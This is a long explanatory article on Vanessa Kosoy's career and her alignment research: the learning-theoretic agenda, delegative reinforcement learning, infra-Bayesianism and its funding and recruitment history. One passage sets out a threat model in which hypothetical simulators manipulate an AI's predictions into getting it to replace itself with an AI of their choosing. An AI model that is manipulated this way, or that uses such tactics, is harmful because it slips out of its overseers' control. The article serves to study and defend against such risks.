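# Vanessa Kosoy's route from software engineering to leading a research agenda in AI alignment theory

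## From software engineering to a research agenda, up to 2019

Vanessa Kosoy works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. She wrote the learning-theoretic agenda, a programme to define agents and alignment with tools from the theory of learning. She and Alex Appel later developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of belief and choice that grew out of that programme. She came to the subject from the software industry. When her first results appeared, she had a bachelor's degree in mathematics but no graduate degree or university post, and she published mostly on internet forums.

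Her career is a good case for anyone asking what independent theory work can achieve. Her output is largely definitions and theorems, which a reader can check without trusting an institution, and she has been fairly open about who paid for it and on what terms. But "independent" needs qualifying, because a research institute was paying her by 2019, and university degrees and a small laboratory came later.

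### A second career

Kosoy gave the fullest account of her early years in an interview with Will Petillo. As a child she expected to become a theoretical physicist. She took a degree in mathematics instead, then chose industry over academia and worked in algorithm engineering, mostly on computer vision. She worked at different times as an engineer, team leader, R&D manager and consultant, and also founded a startup. In a forum comment, Kosoy says she spent 16 years in industry and describes the startup as brief.

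Kosoy's change of direction began by accident, when she came across papers by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter, computer scientists who had proposed mathematical models of general intelligence. The papers had nothing to do with risk, but she liked the mathematics. Further reading took her to LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, and to the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky's warnings fully persuaded her only once she could put them in formal terms. In those terms, an agent's values are a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent is a procedure that chooses actions to make that number large. Under these definitions, an agent can be capable without caring about people.

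Kosoy began posting her ideas on LessWrong in her free time. Invitations to workshops followed, and eventually MIRI offered to pay her for the research she was already doing, which let her cut back on other work. Grants from the Long-Term Future Fund later let her do the research full-time.

The dates are approximate. Kosoy told Petillo that she first came across the topic of existential risk from AI about ten years before they spoke. They spoke after MIRI had turned towards policy work, so that points to the first half of the 2010s. Daniel Filan, introducing her on his podcast AXRP, said in March 2021 that she had started alignment research about five years earlier, and in April 2022, in episode 14, he said about seven. His estimates put the start in 2015 or 2016, perhaps two years after she began reading about the topic. Kosoy doesn't say when MIRI first paid her, but she was a MIRI Research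 Associate by April 2019, when MIRI announced one of her results in *New paper* (2019) and referred to her by that job title.

Kosoy's associateship tied her only loosely to MIRI. She said that MIRI funded her but did not employ her, and that she knew nothing of its internal operation or secrets. She signed the 2019 paper as an "Independent Researcher" and gave a MIRI e-mail address.

Kosoy calls herself an autodidact. She taught herself the theory of learning agents and the alignment problem without a supervisor or a graduate programme. Her M.Sc. thesis, on a question from her own agenda, came years later. She did not teach herself mathematics from scratch, however, and her many years of designing algorithms were also a form of training. She did not work out the case for AI risk alone either. Commenting on a list of arguments about AI danger that she found mostly familiar, she credited much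 of what she already knew to Yudkowsky and the people around him.

### The vocabulary she started from

Four terms from existing theory carry most of the weight in her early work.

A *hypothesis class* is the set of possible descriptions of the world that a learner considers. Someone betting on a coin might consider one hypothesis for each fixed chance of heads.

*Realizability* is the assumption that the true world is exactly one of those hypotheses. It fails if a conjuror swaps the coin between tosses. The standard guarantees depend on this assumption. Kosoy told Filan that if the truth is among the hypotheses, a Bayesian learner's predictions provably converge to what happens, but that if it isn't, there is in general no guarantee.

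*Regret* is how much reward a learner loses compared with a benchmark that already knows the right hypothesis. Suppose one slot machine pays an average of 60 cents a pull and another pays 40. A gambler who spends 100 pulls on the worse machine before settling on the better one has a regret of 20 dollars. If total regret grows more slowly than the number of pulls, the average loss per pull shrinks towards zero, and theorists say the gambler has learned.

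AIXI is Hutter's ideal agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as having a probability distribution over all computable environments and choosing actions that lead to high expected reward. In an unfamiliar video game, AIXI would weigh every program that might be producing the screen and press the button with the best expected score, sometimes pressing one just to find out what it does. No real computer could run it. AIXI is also outside its world and exchanges only actions and observations with it, so the theory cannot describe the agent being built, altered or destroyed. Kosoy discussed this defect at length with Filan.

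### The 2018 agenda

On 4 July 2018 Kosoy posted "The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda" on LessWrong. She aimed to develop a general theory of intelligence in the spirit of AIXI, without some of its defects. Regret bounds, which are proofs that regret stays under a stated limit, would measure how intelligent an agent is. Within the theory, alignment would then become the problem of finding a procedure by which a machine learns a person's values, and proving a regret bound for it. She hoped this would also settle questions that look philosophical, such as what it means for a person to have values yet act on them imperfectly.

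She started from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards, because it requires few assumptions about how the agent works inside. The agent doesn't know its environment at first, and the theorist asks what performance any algorithm could achieve. Kosoy told Petillo that learning in this sense captures most of what people mean by thinking. She also said she wanted a theory broad enough to include humans, since a machine that learns human values needs some model of the people who hold them. She did not start from deep learning, the use of large neural networks, because nobody could say mathematically which hypothesis class those networks learn.

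Whether regret is the right measure is debatable. One commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* argued that an algorithm should be called reasonable only if its regret, averaged over some natural prior, vanishes in the limit. The commenter added that deep reinforcement learning also satisfies such bounds, for a prior that nobody has yet identified. The requirement seems fair, but the claim about deep learning was a conjecture supported by some partial results.

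MIRI's own researchers had started with different problems. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* dealt with logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims one hasn't yet proved or refuted), decision theory, and "Vingean reflection" (how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself). Much of that work used formal logic and proof. If an agent can rewrite its own code, for example, a logician asks whether it can prove that the new version is safe. On Kosoy's approach, a bad rewrite is one more irreversible mistake, and the theorist tries to show that a learner with a good regret bound will avoid it. Both sides agreed that alignment needs more theory than building a powerful system does.

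The agenda rests on the conjecture that intelligence has a simple mathematical core. Kosoy's evidence was that humans evolved in a prehistoric environment, yet landed on the moon. She argued that if the mind were a collection of methods that each solved one problem, evolution on the savannah should almost never have produced something that could also do rocketry. A simple general algorithm would be easier for evolution to find and would also work on new problems. Readers replied that the brain looks very much like a collection of specialized methods. One of them proposed a middle position, with many innovations that each help a little across a broad range of tasks. Kosoy found this plausible, but thought that only a few of the innovations would matter for qualitative performance, for example running time up to a polynomial factor. This is a significant restriction because polynomial factors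 matter in engineering, and her reply leaves open how much one can learn about a particular machine from a theory that ignores them.

Another early reader agreed that the stakes call for high reliability, but expected this degree of rigour to take much longer than the time available. Kosoy has never really denied that risk. In *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, she mostly stood by the philosophy of the 2018 post and was fairly optimistic that the programme leads to a solution, but found it much harder to say whether the solution would come in time.

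### Delegative reinforcement learning

One obstacle in the agenda, the existence of traps, already had a partial answer. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) calls a state a trap if entering it does permanent damage, and gives a small example. An agent starts in a state where it receives a reward of 1 per step. Action *a* keeps it there, while action *b* moves it permanently to a second state where the reward is always 0. A second world is identical except that *a* and *b* are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in has no safe way to find out before choosing. If it picks *a* first with probability *p*, it enters the trap with probability 1 − *p* in the first world and *p* in the second, so any algorithm loses at least half of the available reward on average in at least one of the two worlds.

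Theorists usually avoid this problem in one of two ways. Some assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the world after each one or take past disasters as given when scoring the next episode. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to meet the episodic standard in broad classes of environments explore at random and so end up entering every trap they encounter, which is tolerable in a simulator but not in surgery.

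In the discussion of the 2018 post, she also suggested that humanity may survive largely because its environment is forgiving and a small group can't easily ruin everything. A reader replied that people dealt with ozone-destroying chemicals and nuclear deterrence by thinking ahead, and that it was wrong to assume a forgiving world. Her paper instead lets the agent ask for help.

Kosoy had been working on delegative reinforcement learning for some time before the 2019 paper. In the earlier setting, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, only the advisor knows the reward. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) requires less skill from the advisor. The 2019 paper, which she was due to present that May at a safety workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR, gives a compact version of this work.

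In the paper, Kosoy models the world as a finite Markov decision process, which has finitely many states and actions, and where the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. The agent looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and Kosoy scales the total reward to the same range. On each step the agent either acts or delegates. If it delegates, an advisor picks the action, and the agent sees both the action and the result.

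The advisor must be "ε-sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state it has a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. Even an advisor that picks at random among ten available actions is ε-sane for any ε below one tenth, provided all ten are harmless. The agent must do better than such an advisor, because copying it forever would earn poor rewards.

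The agent begins with *N* hypotheses, each a joint guess about how the world works and how the advisor behaves, and gives them equal probability. It then proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of *T* steps, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts the best plan for that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis still in play gives the advisor some chance of taking that action in that state. If so, the action is safe, since a sane advisor never enters a trap. If not, the agent delegates.
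3. It updates its beliefs on everything it sees, and permanently drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

The agent delegates less over time because each request gives it information. It delegates when the action it would choose under its sampled hypothesis is one the advisor would never take under another hypothesis that hasn't been ruled out. If the advisor takes the action, the other hypothesis is ruled out. If the advisor keeps declining, the sampled hypothesis becomes less probable.

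Kosoy proves that the regret, averaged over the *N* hypotheses, is at most a constant times

η*N* + *t*/*T* + √((1 − γ) *T* ln *N* / η) + ((1 − γ) *T* ln *N* / η²) · (1/ε + *A*),

where *A* is the number of actions and *t* measures how costly a non-fatal mistake can be. The η*N* term pays for the risk of throwing out the true hypothesis, and *t*/*T* for changing plans between intervals. The other two terms are the price of learning, and only the last depends on how good the advisor is. If η shrinks like (1 − γ)^(1/4) and *T* grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four terms shrink at the same rate, (1 − γ)^(1/4). The number of delegations grows only like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Stretch the agent's horizon ten-thousandfold, then, and the bound on its average loss falls to a tenth while its requests for help go up about ten times.

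As far as Kosoy knew, nobody had proved a regret bound in this setting before, but the result is very far from a usable guarantee. The version that holds for every hypothesis separately includes a factor of *N* to the power 1.5, which is 1,000 for a hundred hypotheses. Ignoring the unspecified constant, the bound then has no content until the horizon exceeds a trillion steps. The algorithm also needs tuning in advance to a particular γ, and the proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses.

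MIRI conceded that the models make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions, and listed further results that the paper leaves out. Under certain conditions, the agent never lets anyone tamper with its reward or advice channel, and its advisor can't lead it into allowing it. The protection against traps also covers harmful self-modification. In another variant, the agent can prevent catastrophes that the advisor could not have handled alone.

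The sharpest questions concerned the assumption about the advisor. Kosoy's questioner pointed out that a person who acts sanely when left alone may still not know what to do when handed control halfway through a machine's plan to build, say, a nuclear reactor. Kosoy agreed that this was a real problem. She suggested that the advisor keep a "diary" of its reasoning as part of the environment. The agent would then have to keep up the diary too, so its plans would stay readable. Her questioner thought this was just another name for transparency. Kosoy answered that the transparency would follow from the set-up instead of needing a separate technique, but she did not yet have a formal analysis showing this.

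The more serious limitation is realizability, the requirement that one of the theorem's *N* hypotheses be exactly right about both the world and the advisor. No finite list will contain an exact description of a human advisor. Kosoy's next large project, infra-Bayesianism, was an attempt to do without the realizability assumption.

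## Infra-Bayesianism and the work with Alex Appel, 2020 to 2021

A Bayesian agent shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predict well, but its guarantees depend on realizability, the assumption that one of its hypotheses is true. This assumption fails for an agent in the real world, mainly because the world is too big. As Kosoy explained in her first interview with Filan (2021), an agent has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so each one must be simpler than the agent itself. The world contains the agent, so none of these hypotheses can describe it exactly. Other agents make the problem worse, because two agents usually can't both have exact models of each other, although a powerful agent may be able to model a weaker one exactly.

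An agent with a nearly right hypothesis can still learn badly. Suppose it sees a stream of bits in which the even positions are always 0, while the odd positions are 0 nine times out of ten, in an order the agent has no way to model. The agent considers two hypotheses. Under hypothesis A, even bits are always 0 and odd bits are fair coin flips. Under hypothesis B, even bits are 0 three-quarters of the time and odd bits are 0 four-fifths of the time. Over ten typical pairs of bits, the odd bits favour B by a factor of about 27, and the even bits favour A by a factor of about 18. After a hundred pairs, the odds have moved towards B by a factor of about 80, even though A is exactly right about the even bits. The agent ends up expecting a 1 in a quarter of the even positions, although it has never seen one there. Kosoy described this kind of failure to Filan, in which bits that the agent can't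 model stop it from learning about bits that are perfectly regular.

Adding more hypotheses doesn't solve the problem, because a Bayesian agent can only use hypotheses that are easy to compute. This in effect makes the agent certain, wrongly, that the world is easy to compute.

Appel and Kosoy signed their work with their forum names, Diffractor and Vanessa. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, they noted that learning theorists had classical results that don't assume realizability for offline and online learning, but few for reinforcement learning. The best result Appel and Kosoy found for Bayesian prediction assumed that the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that it settles into a stable statistical pattern. Kosoy commented that the universe will satisfy this assumption at its heat death.

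### How the theory was made

Kosoy had already posted parts of an answer, under the name of incomplete models. Appel found these scattered posts interesting and set out to combine them into one short post. When the two worked through the math, the idea didn't really work. Kosoy then found a more general construction that included the earlier ideas as special cases, and the short post turned into five months of joint work. In August 2020 they published the first parts of a long sequence, which adamShimi, who wrote an explainer, called "really dense".

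According to Appel, Kosoy came up with almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel typed everything up and fleshed out the proof sketches. Appel also wrote that the sequence would not exist without both of them. The history supports this, since trying to write out the old idea in full exposed its faults. Kosoy and Appel, who posts as Diffractor, also called a follow-up post with further results a joint effort.

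Kosoy told Filan that she turns an informal problem into a mathematical one, tries to solve it, and changes the assumptions if the answer makes no sense for the original problem. She starts with the strongest simplifying assumptions that still leave something non-trivial to prove, and once she has a proof, she tries to remove them one at a time. Infra-Bayesianism fits this pattern because it removes realizability, one of the assumptions behind her 2019 theorem.

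Some of the theory was not new. Economists and decision theorists already used sets of probability distributions, under the name "imprecise probability", and Kosoy said she had only vaguely heard of this when she had her idea. She also conceded that Gilboa and Schmeidler had published an equivalent update rule in different mathematical language. She and Appel reformulated that rule, connected the theory to reinforcement learning and regret, and applied it to puzzles about predictors. A decision theorist would probably have known the precedents from the start, but reinforcement learning researchers had barely addressed the problem.

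### Sets of distributions and the worst case

In the simplest case, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that any mixture of two members also belongs to the set. For a single yes-or-no event, a credal set is an interval, such as "the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.45". For the stream of bits, the hypothesis "every even bit is 0" is the set of all distributions that give this statement probability 1. The odd bits can take any values, including sequences that no computer could predict.

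The agent values a plan by its worst case, the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives it. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent can expect at least that much. Averaging over the set would lose this guarantee, because the average is a single distribution and the agent would be an ordinary Bayesian again.

A bet that pays 1 if it rains is worth 0.3 to this agent, and a bet that pays 1 if it stays dry is worth 0.55. Together the two bets pay 1 for certain, so the agent values the pair at 1, more than the 0.85 sum of the separate values. With a single probability distribution, expected values add up exactly. Kosoy prefers to define the whole theory in these terms, as a rule for valuing bets in which hedging can raise the value but never lower it.

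The agent normally has many hypotheses, *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on, with prior probabilities ζ₁, ζ₂ and so on. The value of a plan π is then

ζ₁ · min over *C*₁ of E[*U* | π] + ζ₂ · min over *C*₂ of E[*U* | π] + …,

where *U* is utility. The agent therefore uses ordinary probability between hypotheses and the worst case within each one. If the world lies in one of the sets, the agent can learn this and make use of it.

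### Is this too pessimistic?

One reader of the sequence objected that the worst case for any person is a fatal stroke in the next few seconds, and that nobody sensible chooses plans by how well they do in that case. Kosoy replied that the agent assumes the worst only about what it could never find out, because it still has a prior over many hypotheses. One of them can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent would learn that this hypothesis holds and plan accordingly.

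A discussion under Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction tested this with the example of a gambler who gives 95% probability to the slot machines behaving normally and 5% to "anything could happen", including a meteor strike. In the worst case of the second hypothesis, the gambler dies whatever they do. That hypothesis therefore adds the same amount to the value of every plan and doesn't affect the choice. The questioner answered that some actions, such as tearful goodbyes, keep their value even when a meteor is coming. But these would matter only if they meant giving up very little in the normal world, like phoning one's parents. The questioner would be right if the gambler had a single hypothesis that covered both the meteor and its absence, with no probabilities to separate them. The gambler would then spend a lot of time on goodbyes.

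Kosoy's reply answers the objection as stated, but much now depends on the prior. An agent whose hypotheses are too vague will be timid, and the theory gives no method for writing down a good set of hypotheses for a real machine. The first reader also pointed out that the true world could lie outside all of the sets, and then the agent's worst case isn't really the worst. The theory therefore still requires some realizability, but a much weaker form, since a hypothesis has to be right only about the properties it describes.

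### Updating without abandoning the plan

Plain credal sets cause trouble when the agent learns something. Suppose an agent may or may not get an offer, and call the event that it does *L*. If *L* doesn't happen, the agent simply receives 1. If *L* happens, it must choose between a sure 0.25 and a bet that pays 1 on a win and nothing on a loss. The agent can't decide between two distributions:

- Distribution 1 gives a win probability 0.3, a loss 0.6, and not-*L* 0.1.
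- Distribution 2 gives a win probability 0.1, a loss 0.4, and not-*L* 0.5.

Planning in advance, the agent prefers the bet. Under distribution 1, which is the worst case for both options, the bet is worth 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and the sure sum is worth 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.325.

Now *L* happens. The obvious update is to condition each distribution on *L* separately. The chance of a win becomes 0.3/0.9, or one third, under distribution 1, and 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, under distribution 2. The worst case for the bet is therefore 0.2, so the agent takes the sure 0.25, abandoning its plan even though the plan already allowed for *L*.

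Kosoy and Appel replace each distribution with a pair (*m*, *b*), where *m* is a measure, which is like a probability distribution except that its total need not be 1, and *b* is a constant. For each pair, the agent values a choice at *b* plus the expected payoff under *m*, and it again takes the lowest value in the set. Let *g* be the utility that the agent gets outside *L*. When the agent observes *L*, it keeps only the part of *m* inside *L* and adds to *b* the expected utility from *g* outside *L*, calculated with the old *m*.

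In the example, *b* starts at 0 and *g* is 1. Distribution 1 becomes a measure of 0.3 on a win and 0.6 on a loss, with *b* = 0.1. Distribution 2 becomes a measure of 0.1 on a win and 0.4 on a loss, with *b* = 0.5.

| After observing *L* | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet, conditioning separately | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sure 0.25, conditioning separately | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
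| Bet, using pairs | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Sure 0.25, using pairs | 0.325 | 0.625 | 0.325 |

With the pairs, the agent keeps to the bet. Distribution 2 is bad for the bet, but under it the agent would also have been most likely to collect 1 without having to choose, and *b* records this. The full rule then subtracts the same constant from every value and rescales, which preserves their order. Here it subtracts 0.1 and divides by 0.9, which makes the bet worth one third and the sure sum 0.25.

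An odd consequence of this consistency is that two agents with the same hypotheses and the same evidence can rightly choose differently because of what each would have received in a situation that never arose. If not-*L* had paid 0 instead of 1, the worst cases would have been 0.1 for the bet and 0.125 for the sure sum, and the agent would have planned to take the sure sum and stuck to that plan. A Bayesian can update beliefs without considering goals, but Kosoy told Filan that the infra-Bayesian update depends on the agent's utility function and on what it would have done in the situations that didn't arise.

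### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor called Omega offers an agent two closed boxes. The agent may take only the first box, or both. The second box contains $1,000. Omega has already put $1 million in the first box if it predicted that the agent would take only that one. Otherwise, the first box is empty. Causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes, recommends taking both boxes, since the money is already in place. Agents who take both leave with $1,000, while those who take only the first leave with $1 million.

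Under updateless decision theory, which MIRI researchers favoured, an agent follows whichever policy looked best before it observed anything. Such an agent takes one box, and it also pays in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin and asks for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays $1 million, but only to an agent that would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads gains nothing by paying, but the policy of paying is worth $499,950 on average. Kosoy said that nobody had given updateless decision theory a complete mathematical definition before infra-Bayesianism.

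Her solution has to get around a restriction in reinforcement learning, where an environment can respond to an agent's actions but not directly to its policy. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore use a set of environments, one for each prediction Omega might have made. They add a rule that sends the agent to "Nirvana", a state of infinite reward, if its action contradicts the prediction. The agent will never observe anything that conflicts with this rule, because Omega doesn't make mistakes.

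Under the worst-case rule, the agent takes one box. If it does, it gets $1 million in the environment where Omega predicted this and infinite reward in the other, so the worst case is $1 million. If it takes both, it gets infinite reward where Omega predicted one box and $1,000 where Omega predicted two, so the worst case is $1,000.

Kosoy admitted that she had introduced infinite reward as an ad hoc device. She and Appel later replaced it with an empty set of distributions, which represents an impossible event. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by the usual mathematical convention, so the infinite reward no longer needs a separate rule.

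Kosoy first told Filan that the theory solves "all the paradoxes" of this type, then narrowed this to a very large class of them. The narrower claim is right, because the basic theory can't handle an environment that punishes the agent for what it would do in a situation of probability zero. An example is a version of Newcomb's problem with a transparent first box, which Omega fills only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would take that box alone. If Omega wrongly expects the agent to take both, the box is empty and the agent never gets to prove Omega wrong. Kosoy and Appel found two repairs, both of which Kosoy called a little hacky. One uses infinitely small probabilities, and the other makes the agent occasionally act at random.

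For problems without this feature, she said an agent that repeatedly plays the same finite game will converge to the updateless payoff if its prior includes the relevant hypothesis. This is an advance on an informal principle, but it doesn't settle whether the updateless choice is the rational one, which philosophers still dispute.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

The agent in the 2020 sequence is still separate from its world, as in AIXI. In November 2021 Kosoy and Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, which removes this separation.

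The boundary causes trouble because the laws of physics describe fields and particles, while an agent sees pixels. An agent like AIXI needs "bridge rules" to translate between the two, and these are far more complicated than the laws themselves. Kosoy gave Filan the example of a towel thrown over an AI's camera. A physicist would dismiss the idea that a constant of nature changes whenever all the pixels go black, but for the AI this is a fairly simple hypothesis, because "all pixels black" is a simple event.

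The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a more alarming case. Intelligent beings in a simpler universe could simulate the AI and write its observations somewhere easy to describe. If the hypothesis "I am in their simulation" takes a hundred fewer bits to state than the truth with its bridge rules, a simplicity prior favours it by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. The simulators could then lead the AI to expect a catastrophe unless it replaces itself with an AI of their choosing, and it would do so before the prediction failed.

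A physicalist hypothesis instead describes the universe from no particular viewpoint. It is a joint belief about the physical world and the outputs of all programs. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places where the universe is running it. The universe counts as running a program if a different output from that program would have meant a different physical world. Suppose the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It first assumes that its program raises the left hand when given a red room as input, and then assumes that it raises the right. If the hypothesis gives a different physical world in each case, the agent should expect to see the red room. This test needs credal sets, because with a single probability distribution more or less every program would count as running.

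Kosoy conjectured that agents of this kind in the same universe would tend to agree about it, which would block the simulators' attack. She had not proved this, and the 2021 article also gives no bounds on the agent's losses.

The monotonicity principle has drawn the most doubt. A physicalist agent cares about which programs the universe runs, and the principle requires that it never prefer fewer of them. Filan pointed out that such an agent can't object to a program that amounts to a person who wishes not to exist if it also welcomes one that amounts to a happy person. Under this principle, the destruction of the universe is the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world full of misery can never make things worse.

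The principle comes from the worst-case rule. Any description of the universe might be a coarse version of a finer one that contains more programs, so the agent can be sure that a program is running but never that it isn't. If the agent wanted a program not to run, its worst case would be that the program runs, whatever it did.

Kosoy told Filan that this principle was the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework. Most people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death, so the principle is a serious problem for a theory meant to help machines learn what people value. About a year after publication, she still regarded physicalism as her best guess, but wrote that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents a version without the principle.

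## Grants, recruits and readers, 2020 to 2023

In November 2020, three months after the first infra-Bayesian posts appeared, Kosoy received $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund for work on humanity's long-term prospects. The money let her do research full-time. According to the LTFF's *November 2020* report, ten projects shared about $355,000 in the regular round. Kosoy's grant was more than a quarter of that, and the next largest was at most $55,000.

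Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the decision, wrote that he had not had the chance to understand Kosoy's agenda fully and had relied mainly on references. Researchers at MIRI and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave strongly positive ones, as did a few independent researchers. Almost all of them thought her direction worth pursuing and wanted her to have the money, though not all thought it the most promising in the field. Habryka was more excited about this grant than about any other that round. He had found it very hard to identify people in technical alignment research whose work excited him.

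References can tell a funder quite a lot about a researcher, because people who have argued with her for years know whether her proofs hold up and whether she listens to objections. Habryka also had some first-hand evidence. He had benefited from Kosoy's earlier work on inferring a person's goals from behaviour, and on quantilization, in which an AI picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the top-scoring one. He also pointed to her many critiques of other people's research, which are easier to judge than a new branch of mathematics.

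References are much weaker evidence about whether a theory will ever help to align a real machine. The referees could only guess at that, and their guesses were probably not independent. MIRI was already paying Kosoy, and people who follow this kind of work closely tend to believe that alignment needs deep theory. A learning theorist from outside the field could at least have checked how much of the mathematics was new. The fund did ask Rohin Shah, a safety researcher with no ties to it, for a second opinion on another grant that round, of up to $40,000 to an anonymous student. Still, the fund only needed to know that a capable person would make a serious attempt, and references are decent evidence of that.

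The fund appears to have given Kosoy another $100,000 in January 2023 to cover two years' salary. That would be $50,000 a year, less than the minimum salary for a research job she had advertised the year before, although MIRI was also supporting her. In December 2023, Petillo still introduced her as an independent researcher supported by MIRI and the LTFF.

### The search for colleagues

Kosoy had been trying to recruit for a year when she wrote, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), that her programme had plenty of well-defined problems that people could work on in parallel. She disagreed, at least about her own programme, with Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, who had argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to an existing programme doesn't help much.

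The first advertisement, in March 2022, was for someone to explain infra-Bayesianism. Abram Demski, in *Job Offering* (2022), wrote that several people he had talked to had "bounced off" the existing posts, and he was tempted to call this a near-universal experience. He had worked carefully through the first three posts and gone back to his notes more than once, but he still wasn't fluent enough to use the ideas confidently in his own work. The MIRI job would probably include writing a more accessible account from the ground up and helping with a textbook and exercises. The category theorist Morgan Rogers, in *Infrabayesianism* (2022), passed the advertisement on to colleagues, partly in the hope that they might spot flaws in the theory's abstractions. Someone later asked whether MIRI had hired anyone who went on to produce something, and the reply said yes but gave no details.

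A month later, Kosoy advertised for a mathematician to work on the agenda with her. The employer was the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), a new Israeli charity directed by David Manheim, with Kosoy on its board. Kosoy's *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda* (2022) offered a full-time remote job at $60,000 to $180,000 a year, a range based on academic salaries in the United States. Candidates had to have proved non-trivial original theorems, and Kosoy expected them to produce results with little or no guidance. She listed ten open problems. Asked whom she would hire if she could have anyone, she named Maria-Florina Balcan and Constantinos Daskalakis, two prominent theoretical computer scientists. A reader replied that both surely earned at least $150,000 already, with tenure and access to the world's best graduate students.

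ALTER hired the mathematician Vadim Weinstein with funding from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed soon afterwards, in November 2022. In its end-of-year update, ALTER reported that it was keeping the FTX money in a separate account, in case it could go to the people FTX had defrauded. Because of the grant, ALTER's bank had also barred it from receiving money from international organizations. By mid-2023 ALTER had been promised replacement money from a donor lottery, but it was recruiting a new researcher, which suggests that Weinstein no longer held the job.

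Kosoy also held a prize contest, mainly to find people to hire. *Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER* (2022) offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the agenda before October 2023. An entry had to contain either a difficult new theorem or an unexpected new definition with many natural properties. Four judges would each give every finalist up to 4 points, and a winner needed at least 12. She thought the format had the advantage of picking out researchers who could work with minimal guidance. The contest drew one entry, which the judges found insufficient.

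The terms probably explain much of this. An entrant had to learn a theory that Demski couldn't yet use fluently and then prove something new about it, with no promise of mentoring and no pay unless they won. Commenting on the March advertisement, one reader had said they probably wouldn't take on such a long, difficult project for the chance of a prize, particularly if the result depended on someone's subjective judgement.

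Mentoring worked better. Kosoy mentored a track at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors, and advertised it in October 2023. The track was still aimed at people who had proved difficult theorems, and applicants had to solve mathematical problems. But on its *Agent Foundations* page, MATS promised a weekly one-hour group call, answers to messages usually within a day or two, and detailed feedback on drafts. Kosoy also compiled a self-study list, *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* (2023), and kept using it with her scholars. Two of them, Hanna Gabor and Ali Cataltepe, later published articles, Cataltepe on how to account for computing time in the theory and Gabor on "infra-Bayesian haggling", which Kosoy came to regard as the most promising approach to systems with several agents.

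The programme also brought in a longer-term collaborator, Gergely Szűcs, who posted the results of a research sprint at MATS in February 2023. According to *Announcement: Learning Theory Online Course* (2025), he had a PhD in mathematics from Stanford, had been working with Kosoy for two years, and was about to teach an introductory course.

The two offers aimed at people who needed no help led to one hire, apparently short-lived, and one losing entry, while a weekly call and comments on drafts led to several pieces of research. These numbers are tiny, though, and MATS had its own pool of applicants. There were still more problems than people to work on them, and in a note added to the 2023 overview after these articles appeared, Kosoy wrote that the number of competent researchers was still the bottleneck.

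### Readers who gave up

The comments under Demski's advertisement support his complaint. One reader had got through four posts of the sequence assuming that it described established mathematics. The reader realized that it was original research, explained more or less for the first time, only after searching for video lectures on inframeasures, the theory's basic objects, and finding none. After more reading, the same person still couldn't say in words what an inframeasure was. Another reader, who had a background in mathematics, had given up because they couldn't tell whether the theory was worth the time without already knowing it. A third asked for a self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages that gave the main idea and left some of the details informal.

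In a later review of the introduction by Diffractor and Vanessa, Appel still endorsed the work but expected to explain many of the posts better by starting from scratch, and was writing a "living textbook" to do so. Appel thought the most useful part was a set of exercises from which readers could reinvent much of the theory. The exercises were slow to improve because giving useful feedback meant working through all of them. The first part came out in September 2022.

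Other people also tried to explain the theory. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page lists at least eight new explanations between January 2021 and September 2023, including a video series, a "very non-technical" account and a 12,000-word "redistillation". In March 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth offered $500 to anyone who could explain the theory in the language of game theory.

Kosoy and Appel eventually added a note to the introduction of their 2020 sequence, advising newcomers to start with Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) instead. They wrote that the sequence contained some results that appeared nowhere else, but that its notation was obsolete and they had not optimized it for teaching. The sequence had gone almost straight to the most general objects. Gelb begins with the reasons for wanting such a theory, then summarizes ordinary reinforcement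 learning, including regret, traps and what it means for a set of environments to be learnable, before generalizing those concepts to credal sets. She also moves most of the proofs into separate posts.

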